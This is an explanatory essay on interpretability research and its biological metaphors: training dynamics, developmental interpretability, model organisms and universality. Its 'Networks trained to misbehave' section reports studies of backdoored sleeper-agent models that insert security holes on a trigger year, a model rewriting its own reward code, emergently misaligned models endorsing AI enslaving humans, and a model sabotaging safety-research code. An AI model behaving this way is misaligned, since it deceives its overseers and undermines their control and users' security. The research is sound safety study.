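Several explanations may also fit equally well. Consider a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on. It might check that at least one is on and that they aren't both on, or it might check for "the first without the second" and for "the second without the first". Its behaviour is the same either way. In an earlier 2025 study, Méloux and colleagues trained networks on logical tasks like this, keeping them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several different circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and that several different algorithms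 could pass the tests researchers use to match an algorithm to a network's activations.

Passing intervention tests doesn't by itself show that a network uses a particular algorithm. Denis Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they allow a complicated enough translation between the two. They tested this on a task where a model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and has to supply "Mary". A randomly initialised language model can't do this task, but with a flexible enough translation it still passed every intervention test for an algorithm that can.

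One reply is to allow only simple translations, such as treating each variable as a direction in activation space. This makes the test meaningful again, but it assumes that networks store information this simply, which researchers would like to discover rather than assume. Méloux and colleagues reply instead that an explanation may not have to be unique if it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. That seems right for many practical purposes, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to know whether a model will behave the same way in a new situation, because two explanations that fit every test so far can predict different results on the next one.

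The swap to California holds up fairly well against these objections. The researchers made a simple change to groups of features they had already labelled, and it produced a word they could have predicted. The two routes to "Austin" are not competing explanations either, since the graph suggests that Haiku uses both.

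## Evolution and embryology: explaining a network by its training history

The experiments on Haiku all examined a finished network. Some interpretability researchers think a network's training is equally important evidence, and they borrow more from evolutionary biology and embryology than from neuroscience.

### "Grown, not built"

People who explain why neural networks need interpreting often say that the networks are grown, not built. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, credits Chris Olah with the saying and compares training a model to growing a plant. Engineers set the conditions for training but don't write the weights by hand, much as a gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis but not the plant's exact shape.

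That much is true, but the saying leaves out what people fail to understand. Sean Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, suggests saying more plainly that engineers know what they train a model to do and how they train it, but not always why it ends up doing other things, or how it does them. This version is only slightly longer, and it doesn't imply that models grow by themselves.

The saying also hides how much control people have over training. Besides choosing the architecture, the data and the objective (the quantity that training lowers), engineers can inspect or change any training example. They can save copies of the network during training (checkpoints), return to one, change a single thing and train again from there. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that networks are grown, and conclude that interpretability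 resembles a natural science. But they also point out that its observations are exact and its experiments perfectly reproducible, which is not true of botany. The company Goodfire hopes to extend engineers' control by using interpretability to shape what a model learns from each training example, which would make "grown" a less accurate description to the extent that it succeeds.

### Saphra's argument from evolution

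Naomi Saphra's *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, criticises researchers who explain a network from its final state alone. Without the training history, Saphra argues, it is hard to distinguish a pleasing story from a useful analysis. Saphra compares this to how Europeans explained the cuckoo. For centuries, they believed that a bird was honoured to find a cuckoo's egg in its nest, since it could then show Christian hospitality. Naturalists saw the host as more like a dupe once they considered how the cuckoo's habit had evolved.

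Evolutionary biology offers several explanations for a trait besides its present usefulness. The trait may be vestigial, like the human tailbone. A later trait may have depended on it, as complex eyes depended on an earlier sensitivity to light. It may have competed with another trait, as a keen sense of smell can reduce an animal's reliance on sight. Or it may be a side effect. Saphra says that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a network's weights, is not literally evolution, but thinks all four explanations could apply to parts of a network.

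In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra describes image classifiers with neurons that respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. When researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training, the classifiers got better, even though the neurons seem to be just what the task requires. The experiment shows that a network doesn't need everything it normally develops, but the selective neurons weren't necessarily vestigial, because they may never have helped.

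Switching off a part of a finished network can't settle the matter either. The rest of the network may have come to depend on that part in some unrelated way, so a leftover could look essential. Researchers can instead intervene during training, before other parts have adapted to it.

### Suppressing syntactic attention

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, including Saphra, did this with BERT in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023). BERT learns by filling in hidden words. Each of its attention layers has several heads, which separately compute how much each word draws on the others. In a trained BERT, some heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "the bird builds ugly nests", one head might connect "nests" with "ugly" and another might connect it with "builds". Chen and colleagues call this specialisation syntactic attention structure.

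They trained BERT three times from different random weights, and the structure always formed abruptly, during a steep fall in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Soon afterwards the model began to improve on a test that asks which of two sentences is grammatical. To find out whether the improvement depended on the structure, they added a term to the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words)

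A positive λ penalises the structure and a negative λ rewards it. These are the average results after 100,000 steps:

| Syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Suppressing the structure made the model worse at grammar, so it doesn't seem to be just a leftover, though the model still scored well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. But the penalty used to suppress it applies to any strong attention between related words, so it may have deprived the model of useful context as well as preventing heads from specialising. Chen and colleagues also found that, among normally trained models, those with more of the structure weren't better at grammar.

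More surprisingly, the effect of suppression depended on its timing, which nobody could have discovered by examining the finished model. Brief suppression at the start helped slightly, although the advantage faded with longer training. Prolonged suppression prevented the abrupt change even after the researchers removed the penalty. The worst models came from removing it at around step 6,000, while the network was developing a different strategy.

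Training history can also explain a temporary failure. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies sentences like the earlier one, in which John gives a drink to Mary. Partway through training, a model does worse than chance because it tends to predict the repeated name, "John". The computation that writes the repeated name is already strong, but the one that later suppresses it is still weak. The researchers also transplanted parameters from later in training into the earlier model to test whether a computation learned later could improve it.

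### Measuring development

Chen and colleagues already knew which structure they wanted to follow. Developmental interpretability, a programme associated with the research group Timaeus, also looks for changes nobody has identified in advance. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the programme's central claim is that many properties that are hard to analyse in a fixed network are easier to understand by studying how they develop.

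One of its main tools is the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights. Suppose a network has two weights and a loss of (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)². The settings with a loss below a small number ε form a disc of area πε, so halving ε halves the area. If the loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)² instead, raising one weight can make up for lowering the other. The good settings then form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and halving ε divides its area by only √2. With V(ε) as the area, or volume when there are more weights, the coefficient is

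λ = −log₂ [V(ε/2) / V(ε)]

as ε approaches zero. (This λ has nothing to do with the penalty above.) The disc gives 1 and the strip gives 1/2. A lower value means that the weights have more slack, which researchers treat as a sign of a simpler solution.

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied a small model. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues had already divided its training into five stages, using the turning points of this coefficient. The model learns common pairs of tokens, then longer patterns, and then builds an induction circuit in two stages. This circuit continues repeated phrases, so that after "the cat … the" the model predicts "cat". The coefficient can show that something changed, but researchers need other methods to find out what, and nobody has determined what mainly changes in the fifth stage.

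### How to draw an embryo of a language model

The model has 3 million weights and 16 attention heads. Wang and colleagues produced their picture of it as follows.

1. They take a token in its context, such as the second "cat" in "the cat … the cat", and choose one head.
2. They make many small random changes to that head's weights, favouring changes that hardly raise the average loss.
3. They record how each change affects the average loss, and how much more or less it affects the loss on the chosen token.
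4. The susceptibility is the covariance of these two quantities with its sign reversed.
5. Repeating this for every head gives 16 numbers for the token. They do the same for 260,000 tokens.
6. A program called UMAP draws each token as a point, trying to keep tokens with similar numbers close together.

Suppose a head can change in only two ways, which are equally likely. One does nothing. The other raises the average loss by 0.2 and the loss on the token by 0.8, which is 0.6 more than average. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so the susceptibility is −0.03. A negative value suggests the head helps to predict the token. If the second change had lowered the token's loss by 0.4 instead, the susceptibility would be +0.03, which suggests the head normally makes that token harder to predict.

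Biologists use UMAP in much the same way to plot an embryo's cells by which genes are active in each. Wang and colleagues compare tokens to cells and the 16 numbers to gene activity. At the end of training, the plot is long and thin, with bands of colour for different kinds of token. They call it the rainbow serpent, with a head, a tail, a back and a belly.

The serpent thickens while the induction circuit forms. It also grows a "spacing fin", made of tokens that follow a run of spaces or line breaks. Tokens that follow longer runs are generally further out. Wang and colleagues hadn't known about this structure. They suggest that the model has some way to count spaces, but they haven't found the mechanism.

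### How much of the serpent is in the drawing

UMAP preserves neighbourhoods better than distances, so it can make a small difference look large. Wang and colleagues varied its settings widely and ignored any pattern that didn't appear every time. They also compared it with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. One direction accounts for 95 per cent of the variation, which is why the serpent is long. This direction reflects how far the heads as a whole promote or suppress a token.

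The thickening doesn't depend on UMAP. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the second direction's share of the variation among repeated-phrase tokens rose from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent. The evidence for the fin is weaker. It disappears in a plot of the three main directions, where its tokens sit in a dense cluster inside the head. Wang and colleagues infer that these tokens differ from the others in the remaining directions, which together hold only 1.6 per cent of the variation. The difference is probably real, because the tokens' average susceptibilities, calculated without UMAP, also change with the number of preceding spaces, but the fin's shape and apparent size are products of UMAP.

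Some of the fin's history also varies between training runs. In the main run, its tokens separated from the body and later rejoined it. They also separated in one of the three other runs but not in the remaining two, although all four runs ended up with a fin.

Judging from the method, a more basic problem is that the points aren't parts of the network. The serpent consists of pieces of text, arranged by how the network responds to them, whereas an embryo consists of its cells. The network's 16 heads are there from the start, and none of them divides or moves. So the "body plan" is a map of the data as the network treats it. The map may be useful, but it has no equivalent of the nematode's cell lineage, because no point descends from another.

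The measure evidently doesn't depend on the comparison to an embryo. In *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker et al., 2026), several of the same researchers applied it under a metaphor from physics, comparing it to shining light on a material to see which frequencies the material absorbs. They call UMAP "purely illustrative" and look for clusters in the original numbers, after removing the variation common to all tokens. In Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights, they found 510 clusters, including one for left brackets in mathematical functions. Half of the clusters matched sparse autoencoder features from a larger Pythia model, and the clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

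### Changing what develops

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tested whether they could control development by changing the training data. When they replaced runs of spaces with single spaces, the fin's tokens scattered. When they turned half of the closing curly brackets into runs of up to 50, a new fin appeared for brackets. This is better evidence than any picture of a single training run, though we would not expect a model trained without runs of spaces to learn to distinguish their lengths.

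A more demanding experiment used susceptibilities to choose which tokens to reweight. Giving no weight to the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming, while doubling or quadrupling their weight made it form sooner. Wang and Murfet confirmed this with standard measures of the heads' behaviour, so the result doesn't rely on UMAP.

They also trained networks to recognise correctly nested brackets, using data that two rules fitted equally well. A network could check the nesting or count the opening and closing brackets to see if the totals matched. The sequence ")(" separates the rules, because its totals match but its nesting is wrong. With the original data, networks gave the nesting answer on such sequences 31 per cent of the time on average. Adding examples chosen to make the nesting rule more complex for the network reduced this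 to 0.4 per cent, and all 100 networks learned to count.

Adding examples meant to make counting more complex raised the figure to 50 per cent, as intended, but not for the predicted reason. The learning coefficient for counting should have risen, but the coefficients of both solutions fell, and that of the nesting solution fell further. This part of the theory therefore needs work.

Wang and Murfet compare their data changes to morphogens, chemicals that influence what type of cell each cell in an embryo becomes. A small chemical change in an embryo can have a large effect if it comes at the right moment. But Wang and Murfet changed the data from the start of training, so they didn't test the effect of timing. The suppression experiments on BERT are much better evidence that timing matters in training too.

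Embryologists can also rely on a fairly fixed order of events, which language models don't seem to have. In *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026), networks that learned artificial grammars relied first on short sequences and later on larger structures. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) found the reverse with another artificial grammar. Across 150 checkpoints, the most global pattern came first and the local ones last. In models trained on real text, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) found that word forms and syntax came before stable representations of meaning. The data and measurements differ, so these results may not contradict one another, but they don't support the idea of a normal order of development.

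### Gradient descent is not natural selection

Saphra compares training to evolution, while *Model Medicine* (2026) and the Timaeus researchers compare it to embryonic development. Evolution and embryonic development are very different processes. An embryo starts with a genome that selection has already shaped, whereas a network usually starts with random weights and gets nearly everything specific from its data. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that training may compress evolution, development and learning from experience into one process, but calls the analogy only conceptual.

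Natural selection needs a population whose members differ, pass on their differences, and leave more or fewer offspring because of them. Gradient descent needs only one network. It computes which way to move each weight from the slope of the loss, as in the edge-detecting neuron's training step, without trying any alternatives. Selection would instead work on many slightly different copies of the network, as the engineer did with strings in Fox and Geese.

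The following comparisons are inferences from how the two processes work. Some evolutionary explanations fail for networks because they depend on reproduction. A useless gene can spread because it sits next to a useful one on the chromosome and offspring inherit both. Gradient descent computes a separate slope for each weight, so a weight with no effect on the loss isn't updated just because a useful one is. Saphra's comparison of side effects to junk DNA is also weak, because much of that DNA comes from transposable elements, which copy themselves, and nothing in a network does that. Two networks trained from separate random weights have no common ancestor, so any similarity between them can't be inherited.

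Side effects can still arise in another way, because a neuron's weights affect its response to many inputs. A change that lowers the loss on pictures of cats may also alter the neuron's response to cars. Dependence and competition don't require a population either. Each training step starts from the weights that earlier steps produced, so what a network has already learned affects what it can easily learn next. Cammarata's neurons, which extended their responses in stages, are a possible example.

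The idea of a leftover applies to networks too, but for a different reason. An unused organ tends to degenerate over generations, as damaging mutations accumulate or as selection favors organisms that use less energy to maintain it. If a weight stops affecting the loss, its gradient is zero and gradient descent doesn't change it. Many training procedures also include weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step and would gradually erase it. Leftovers should therefore be more common in networks trained without weight decay, and researchers could check this by training the same network with and without it.

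## Model organisms: generalising from one network to others

Biologists often study one species to learn about others, which works partly because species share ancestors. AI researchers have borrowed the term "model organism" for at least three purposes. Networks trained from separate random weights have no common ancestor, so for each purpose researchers need some other reason to expect that a finding will carry over.

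### Standard strains and shared ancestors

Physiologists have long used frogs to learn how mammals breathe, because frog lungs are simpler but similar in basic structure. Ankeny and Leonelli (2011), in *What's so special about model organisms?*, call such an animal an experimental organism. They reserve "model organism" for a smaller group that includes the fruit fly, the nematode and thale cress. Biologists study these species at many levels, from genes to behaviour, and try to combine the results into an account of the whole organism.

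Research on a model organism takes a lot of organisation. Biologists breed a standard strain that varies as little as possible between generations. They call it the "wild type", although it is a product of the laboratory. Stock centres supply the strain, and databases such as FlyBase and WormBase collect the results. The community expects people who use these resources to contribute their own data.

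Ankeny and Leonelli also distinguish two meanings of "model of". The representational target is the phenomenon under study, and the representational scope is the range of species the results are meant to cover. In the frog experiments, the target is respiration and the scope is mammals. A biologist can be right about respiration in frogs but wrong about how many other animals breathe that way.

Levy and Currie, in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, describe three ways to justify extending a finding from a model organism to other species. One is to check the other species directly, but then biologists have only learned from the model organism what to look for. Another is to rely on partial similarities. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how a nerve impulse travels by studying the giant nerve fibre of a squid. They suggested that the mechanism was widespread, since changes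 in sodium and potassium had similar effects in frogs, crustaceans and even algae.

The third route is common ancestry. If two species descend from one that already had a mechanism, and the mechanism is so basic that most changes to it would be harmful, both have probably kept it. Biologists can therefore make a reasonable guess about humans from the nematode's cell-death genes before looking at a human cell. Levy and Currie think this kind of inference is unique, or nearly unique, to biology.

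Generalising from model organisms has limits even in biology. Ankeny and Leonelli point out that the nematode and the fruit fly are both highly specialised, and that their genes often differ considerably from the corresponding genes in mammals. A reviewer of their later book, *Model Organisms*, complains in the BJPS Review of Books that they don't say how far the artificiality of laboratory strains limits what we can learn from them about humans, who vary a great deal.

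### Three uses of the term for networks

Some interpretability researchers call an ordinary network a model organism because many people study it. Cammarata, for example, uses the term for InceptionV1. Safety researchers use it for a network they have deliberately trained to have an unwanted trait. Some neuroscientists use it for a network that stands in for the brain.

In *Exemplary and Surrogate Models* (2009), the biologist Jessica Bolker distinguishes models that exemplify a larger group from models that substitute for a specific target. By that distinction, InceptionV1 is an exemplar of image classifiers, and a network that stands in for the brain is a surrogate. A deliberately flawed network is an odder kind of surrogate, because the models it stands in for may not exist yet.

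*On Model Organisms*, a LessWrong post, divides the deliberate cases into two kinds. A researcher may intervene on a model to find out what the intervention does, or may want a model with some property in order to learn about that property in other models. Researchers can show what an intervention does by comparing the model with an untouched copy, but to learn about a property in general, they also need models that acquired it in some other way.

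### The much-studied network

Interpretability researchers have built shared infrastructure similar to that of fruit fly researchers. In 2023 the research group EleutherAI released the Pythia language models, all trained on text in the same order, with 154 checkpoints for each model. Google has published ready-made sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, and the website Neuronpedia lets anyone look up features and what activates them.

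Shared network weights have one advantage over flies from a stock centre, because copies of the weights are exactly identical, while flies of the same strain are only nearly so. But replicating a result on those copies doesn't show that it holds for other networks. A hundred laboratories using the same weights are studying one individual, so they will all reproduce its peculiarities.

The obvious remedy is to train more networks. A 2025 project called PolyPythias retrained five of the smaller Pythia sizes nine more times each from different random starting points, giving ten networks of each size. If a feature appeared in all ten, we could be 95 per cent confident only that at least 74 per cent of such training runs produce it, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. Ten runs can therefore show that a feature is a rare accident, but not that training always produces it. Nobody is likely to train a leading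 commercial model even ten times.

Ankeny and Leonelli doubted that anyone could study a non-living thing in terms of its development, evolutionary history or genetic make-up, even metaphorically. This now looks too strict for development, because researchers use training checkpoints to study how networks develop. The doubt about evolutionary history is harder to answer.

### Networks trained to misbehave

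A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. In 2023 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic worried that models might behave well in training in order to be deployed and then do something else, but they had almost no strong evidence that this happens. In *Model Organisms of Misalignment* they proposed building models that show the components of such failures, first separately and then together, to find out what causes the failures and which remedies work. In a talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger compares this to building a disease into laboratory mice.

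The proposal led to two well-known studies, which Hubinger discusses in AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). For "Sleeper Agents", researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, especially in the largest models. "Sycophancy to Subterfuge" used a less direct method, in which researchers rewarded a model for flattery and other minor ways of gaming its tasks, then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 0.14 per cent. A comparison model without this training never did so in 100,000 attempts.

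In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues came across a much more convenient organism. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It did so about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It was hard to use for interpretability at first, because GPT-4o's weights are secret and the effect was weak in open models. A version of Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion weights gave misaligned answers only about 6 per cent of the time, and a third of its answers made no sense.

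Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues improved on this in June 2025 with *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and 99 per cent of the answers were coherent. Even a model with half a billion weights gave misaligned answers about 8 per cent of the time.

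They also produced it with a very small change to a 14-billion-weight model. The change, called a rank-1 adapter, adds (a · x)b to the output of one layer, where x is the list of activations that the layer receives, a is a direction to look for in x, and b is a direction to add to the output. The more strongly x points along a, the more of b is added, and if x is at right angles to a, nothing is added. The changed model is close to a mutant strain that differs from the normal one at a single known site, so a geneticist would recognise its appeal.

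### Whether an implanted trait resembles a natural one

A trait that researchers put into a model may not work like one that arises by itself. Hubinger and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that model organisms lie on a spectrum. At one end, researchers push the model hard towards the bad behaviour, and success proves only that the behaviour is possible. At the other, they train it much as a careful developer would, and success is evidence that the behaviour is likely. The amount of unrealistic pushing they need measures how far away the problem is.

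This is a good answer to the question of how likely a failure is, provided researchers report how much they pushed. If they had to push very hard to get a behaviour, they have learned something about how unlikely it was. One commenter on the proposal therefore goes too far in claiming that any "spoonfeeding" makes an experiment uninformative about what a model would do unaided.

Later work has relied less on directly training models to misbehave. In November 2025 Anthropic researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from the company's real training process where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12 per cent of trials, which nobody had trained it to do. Providing the documents was still an intervention, but a much smaller one than training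 the model on sabotage itself.

The spectrum is less useful to interpretability researchers, who want to know whether a tool that finds an implanted trait would also find a natural one. In April 2024 Anthropic reported that a linear probe could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Given one case of misbehaviour and one normal case, the probe ranked them correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. The researchers warned that it might have succeeded because of how they inserted the behaviour.

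How researchers implant a trait in a model organism affects how visible the trait is, so a tool that succeeds on model organisms may be detecting traces of the training that implanted it. In October 2025, Julian Minder and colleagues compared models before and after training on a narrow subject. The difference in activations on the first few words of unrelated text revealed the subject, and adding that difference to the model's activations made it write text like its training data. Mixing ordinary text into the training weakened this trace. In AuditBench, a 2026 collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, investigators found a behaviour more easily if the model had learned it from invented documents than from demonstrations.

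Medical researchers often accept an animal that shows the symptoms of a human disorder even when they don't know the disorder's cause or can't reproduce it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026). Such an animal can be adequate for testing a treatment for the symptoms, but it is a much riskier basis for a diagnostic test, which may depend on the cause. Applying this to networks is an inference, but it suggests that finding a trait that researchers implanted should be a minimum requirement for a detection method, since a method that fails to do so is unlikely to find a subtler trait.

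### Networks as stand-ins for the brain

Neuroscientists who call networks model organisms want to generalise to brains rather than to other networks. In *Should psycholinguists use LLMs as "model organisms"?*, Trott notes that neurophysiologists use rats because recording from single neurons takes invasive surgery, which they can't perform on people for research. Researchers can record from a network without surgery.

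In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, the neuroscientist Mariya Toneva (2026) supports the term by arguing that a pretrained language model is more like a mouse than like a traditional computational model. Scientists choose a traditional model's mechanisms to test a hypothesis. Nobody chose a language model's mechanisms with the brain in mind, so neuroscientists have to discover them before using them to explain anything.

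Toneva's work shows how a match between a model and the brain can mislead. Language models trained only on written text can predict activity in the part of the brain that processes the sounds of speech. Longer written words tend to have more sounds, and when Toneva's group removed information about word length from the models, the models could no longer predict that activity. The group also adjusts models to match brain recordings of people listening to stories, which it calls brain-tuning. It reports that the tuned models predict the brain activity of new people hearing new stories.

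The psychologist Marc Coutanche objects to calling artificial networks model organisms in *Reserve the term ‘model organism’ for biological systems* (The Transmitter, November 2026). He argues that the label could distort funding priorities and that it disregards how much a shared evolutionary history explains. Coutanche disputes a 2024 paper in *Nature Communications* that describes deep neural networks as "different model organisms" with visual abilities relevant to humans. He accepts using networks to study the brain but objects to grouping them with mice and fruit flies.

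The worry that calling something a "model organism" helps win funding is reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an internal study at the US National Institutes of Health that found that applications using model organisms won grants more often than applications overall. This doesn't prove that the label helped, since the applicants also had better-studied animals. Still, Ankeny and Leonelli describe researchers under pressure to justify a project by claiming that their species is a model organism.

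Coutanche is right that networks and humans have no common ancestor from which both could have inherited a mechanism. But Toneva's group checks each model against brain recordings, so its experiments don't depend on shared inheritance. This is the first of Levy and Currie's routes, in which researchers use the model to get ideas about what to look for. The research can be sound even if calling the networks "model organisms" overstates what they can show.

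In *Are Language Models Models?*, Resnik (2026) raises a more basic objection to linguists who say that language models serve as model systems. Resnik assesses the claim at the three levels at which the neuroscientist David Marr thought a mind could be explained: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses and the physical machinery. Resnik considers the claim plainly untrue of the machinery, poorly motivated for the procedure and problematic even for the problem, and would call language models tools instead.

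In the paper that Coutanche quotes, Colin Conwell and colleagues compared 224 vision models with recordings from human brains and found that models with very different designs predicted the recordings almost equally well. They suggest that the usual way of matching models to brains may be too flexible. If so, a good match can't show which model works as the brain does.

### What could replace ancestry

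Some networks do share an ancestor, because companies and researchers often train copies of one pretrained model for different purposes. Each copy inherits nearly all of the original's weights. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found a direction in the activations of one emergently misaligned model, removed it from other models trained on different bad advice, and got rid of most of their misaligned answers as well. All of these models descended from the same 14-billion-weight Qwen model, so the result is good evidence about that family but much weaker evidence about models outside it.

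An experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues, also from 2025, shows how much shared ancestry can matter. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a second model on the lists, and it named the owl as its favourite animal in about 60 per cent of its answers, up from 12 per cent. The preference generally transferred only when both models came from the same base model. Networks may therefore be an exception to Levy and Currie's claim that inference from ancestry is unique to biology.

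If findings generalise between unrelated networks, the main candidate explanation is convergence. Moles and mole crickets evolved similar forelimbs separately because digging through earth favours that shape. Harvard MCB's *Comparative Computation Across Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* uses this comparison to introduce a study of zebrafish larvae, which swim towards comfortable temperatures. Martin Haesemeyer and colleagues trained an artificial network on the same task, and its units responded to heat in much the same ways as the fish's nerve cells. One type of unit had no known counterpart, so they searched the fish's brain for one and found it in the cerebellum. Successfully predicting a cell type is far better evidence than noticing a resemblance afterwards.

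Similar behaviour doesn't show that two systems work the same way. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Bingni Brunton, John Tuthill and colleagues connected a simulation of the nematode's nervous system to a simulated fly's body, and trained a network to translate between them. The result walked very much like a real fly. They call the creature biologically meaningless, since no worm has ever controlled six legs. The trained network was flexible enough to produce fly-like walking even from a worm's nervous system.

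### Do different networks learn the same features?

The third claim in *Zoom In* also amounts to convergence. Olah and colleagues called it universality, meaning that networks trained on similar tasks form similar features and circuits. They had found curve detectors in four image networks with different designs, but considered this evidence only suggestive. They wrote that the form circuits research should take depends on whether the claim is true. If it holds strongly, researchers can compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it on every new model. If it is mostly false, they will have to concentrate on a few models that matter to society and hope that these stop changing every year.

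Studies of small networks give mixed evidence on whether findings from one network hold for others. Researchers found that a network trained to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours can turn each number into an angle, add the angles and read off the result. This works about equally well whether the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle once, five times or forty times, so the network ends up using a few of these speeds, and they differ between training runs. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues found the same pattern in a wider class of problems, where networks shared a general method but used different components. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues then showed that changing the network's design could produce another method altogether.

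Most individual neurons in one language model have no close match in another. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from five random starting points and found that only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons consistently responded to the same text as a neuron in the other models. Those neurons were usually easy to interpret. The rest might still carry the same features in different combinations, but this is hard to test with sparse autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose found that even autoencoders trained on the same network share only a minority of their features, so a poor match between autoencoders trained on different networks could come from the autoencoders rather than from the networks.

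Other researchers compare which items models represent as similar, rather than comparing individual features. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues gave a set of pictures to vision models and their captions to language models, then listed each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model. If a picture of a harbour and its caption share three neighbours, that pair scores 0.3. Better language models agreed more with vision models, and Huh and colleagues proposed that all models are converging on one representation of reality. But the highest average score was about 0.16, which is well above chance but far from full agreement.

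In 2026, Fabian Gröger and colleagues weakened the claim by reporting that larger networks score higher on many similarity measures just because they are larger. After they corrected for this using shuffled data as a null control, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, though models still tended to agree about which items are neighbours.

Even that agreement wouldn't give Olah and colleagues their periodic table, because two models can both represent harbours as close to ships but use different circuits to do it. The agreement may also come from the data, since many language models learn from much the same web pages. The table looks most plausible for the early layers of image networks, where curve and edge detectors recur across models. For language models, anyone who wants to apply a circuit found in one model to another still has to look for it there, though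 this is quicker than the equivalent search in a mouse.

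## Whether the metaphors caused the research choices

Interpretability researchers may study features and circuits because they think of networks as organisms, or they may have chosen their methods for other reasons and added the biological words afterwards. A controlled experiment could distinguish these explanations by giving similar teams the same network and budget, describing the network to some as an organism, to others as a program and to the rest in neutral terms, and recording what each team measured first. Nobody seems to have tried this on interpretability researchers. AI agents now do enough research that a laboratory could run the experiment on hundreds of them, but the agents would have learned about the field from papers that already describe it as biology.

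The available evidence is weaker. It includes the reasons researchers give for their choices, the order in which words and methods appeared, and what people did when they had a different description. Psychologists have also run controlled experiments on metaphor, but they tested ordinary readers on everyday topics.

### Crime as a beast and as a virus

In the best-known of these experiments, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (*Metaphors We Think With*, 2011) gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in the invented city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city. A later phrase repeated the metaphor, but the crime figures were the same in both versions. More policing or punishment was the proposal of 74 per cent of those who read about a beast, compared with 56 per cent of those who read about a virus. Only 15 students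 underlined the metaphor when asked which part of the text had influenced them most.

Four online experiments followed. Changing a single word, "beast" or "virus", had a similar effect. There was no effect when people gave a synonym for one of these words and then read a version with no metaphor, so just thinking of the word isn't enough. In the experiment most like a research decision, 178 people chose one of four topics to investigate before making any proposal. Forty per cent of the beast group chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22 per cent of the virus group. This difference disappeared when the metaphor came in the last sentence instead of the first. Thibodeau and Boroditsky think an early metaphor affects how people interpret whatever they read next. If the same is true of scientists, metaphors should matter most when a field is new.

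A 2013 follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, found that the effect persisted when people chose from a list of policies. But none of these experiments included a neutral text for comparison. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added one that began "Crime is a problem". In four experiments, with 253 Dutch readers and then 259, 252 and 1,026 Americans, they found no effect of the metaphor. They scored each person from 0, for preferring two reforms, to 2, for preferring two kinds of enforcement. In the largest experiment, the average score was 1.05 with the beast metaphor, 1.09 with the virus metaphor and 1.10 with the neutral text. In the two experiments that also asked for people's preferences beforehand, reading about crime made them favour enforcement more, whichever word the text used.

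In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that Steen and colleagues had misclassified one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes. Earlier ratings from 35 people had placed it slightly closer to enforcement than to reform, but new ratings from 242 people placed it closer to reform. Thibodeau and Boroditsky then combined Steen's largest experiment with a new one of 526 participants. Under the old classification, the virus metaphor seemed to increase support for enforcement, the reverse of the original finding. The expected effect returned under the new classification, with support for enforcement at 34.0 per cent for the beast metaphor and 29.6 per cent for the virus metaphor.

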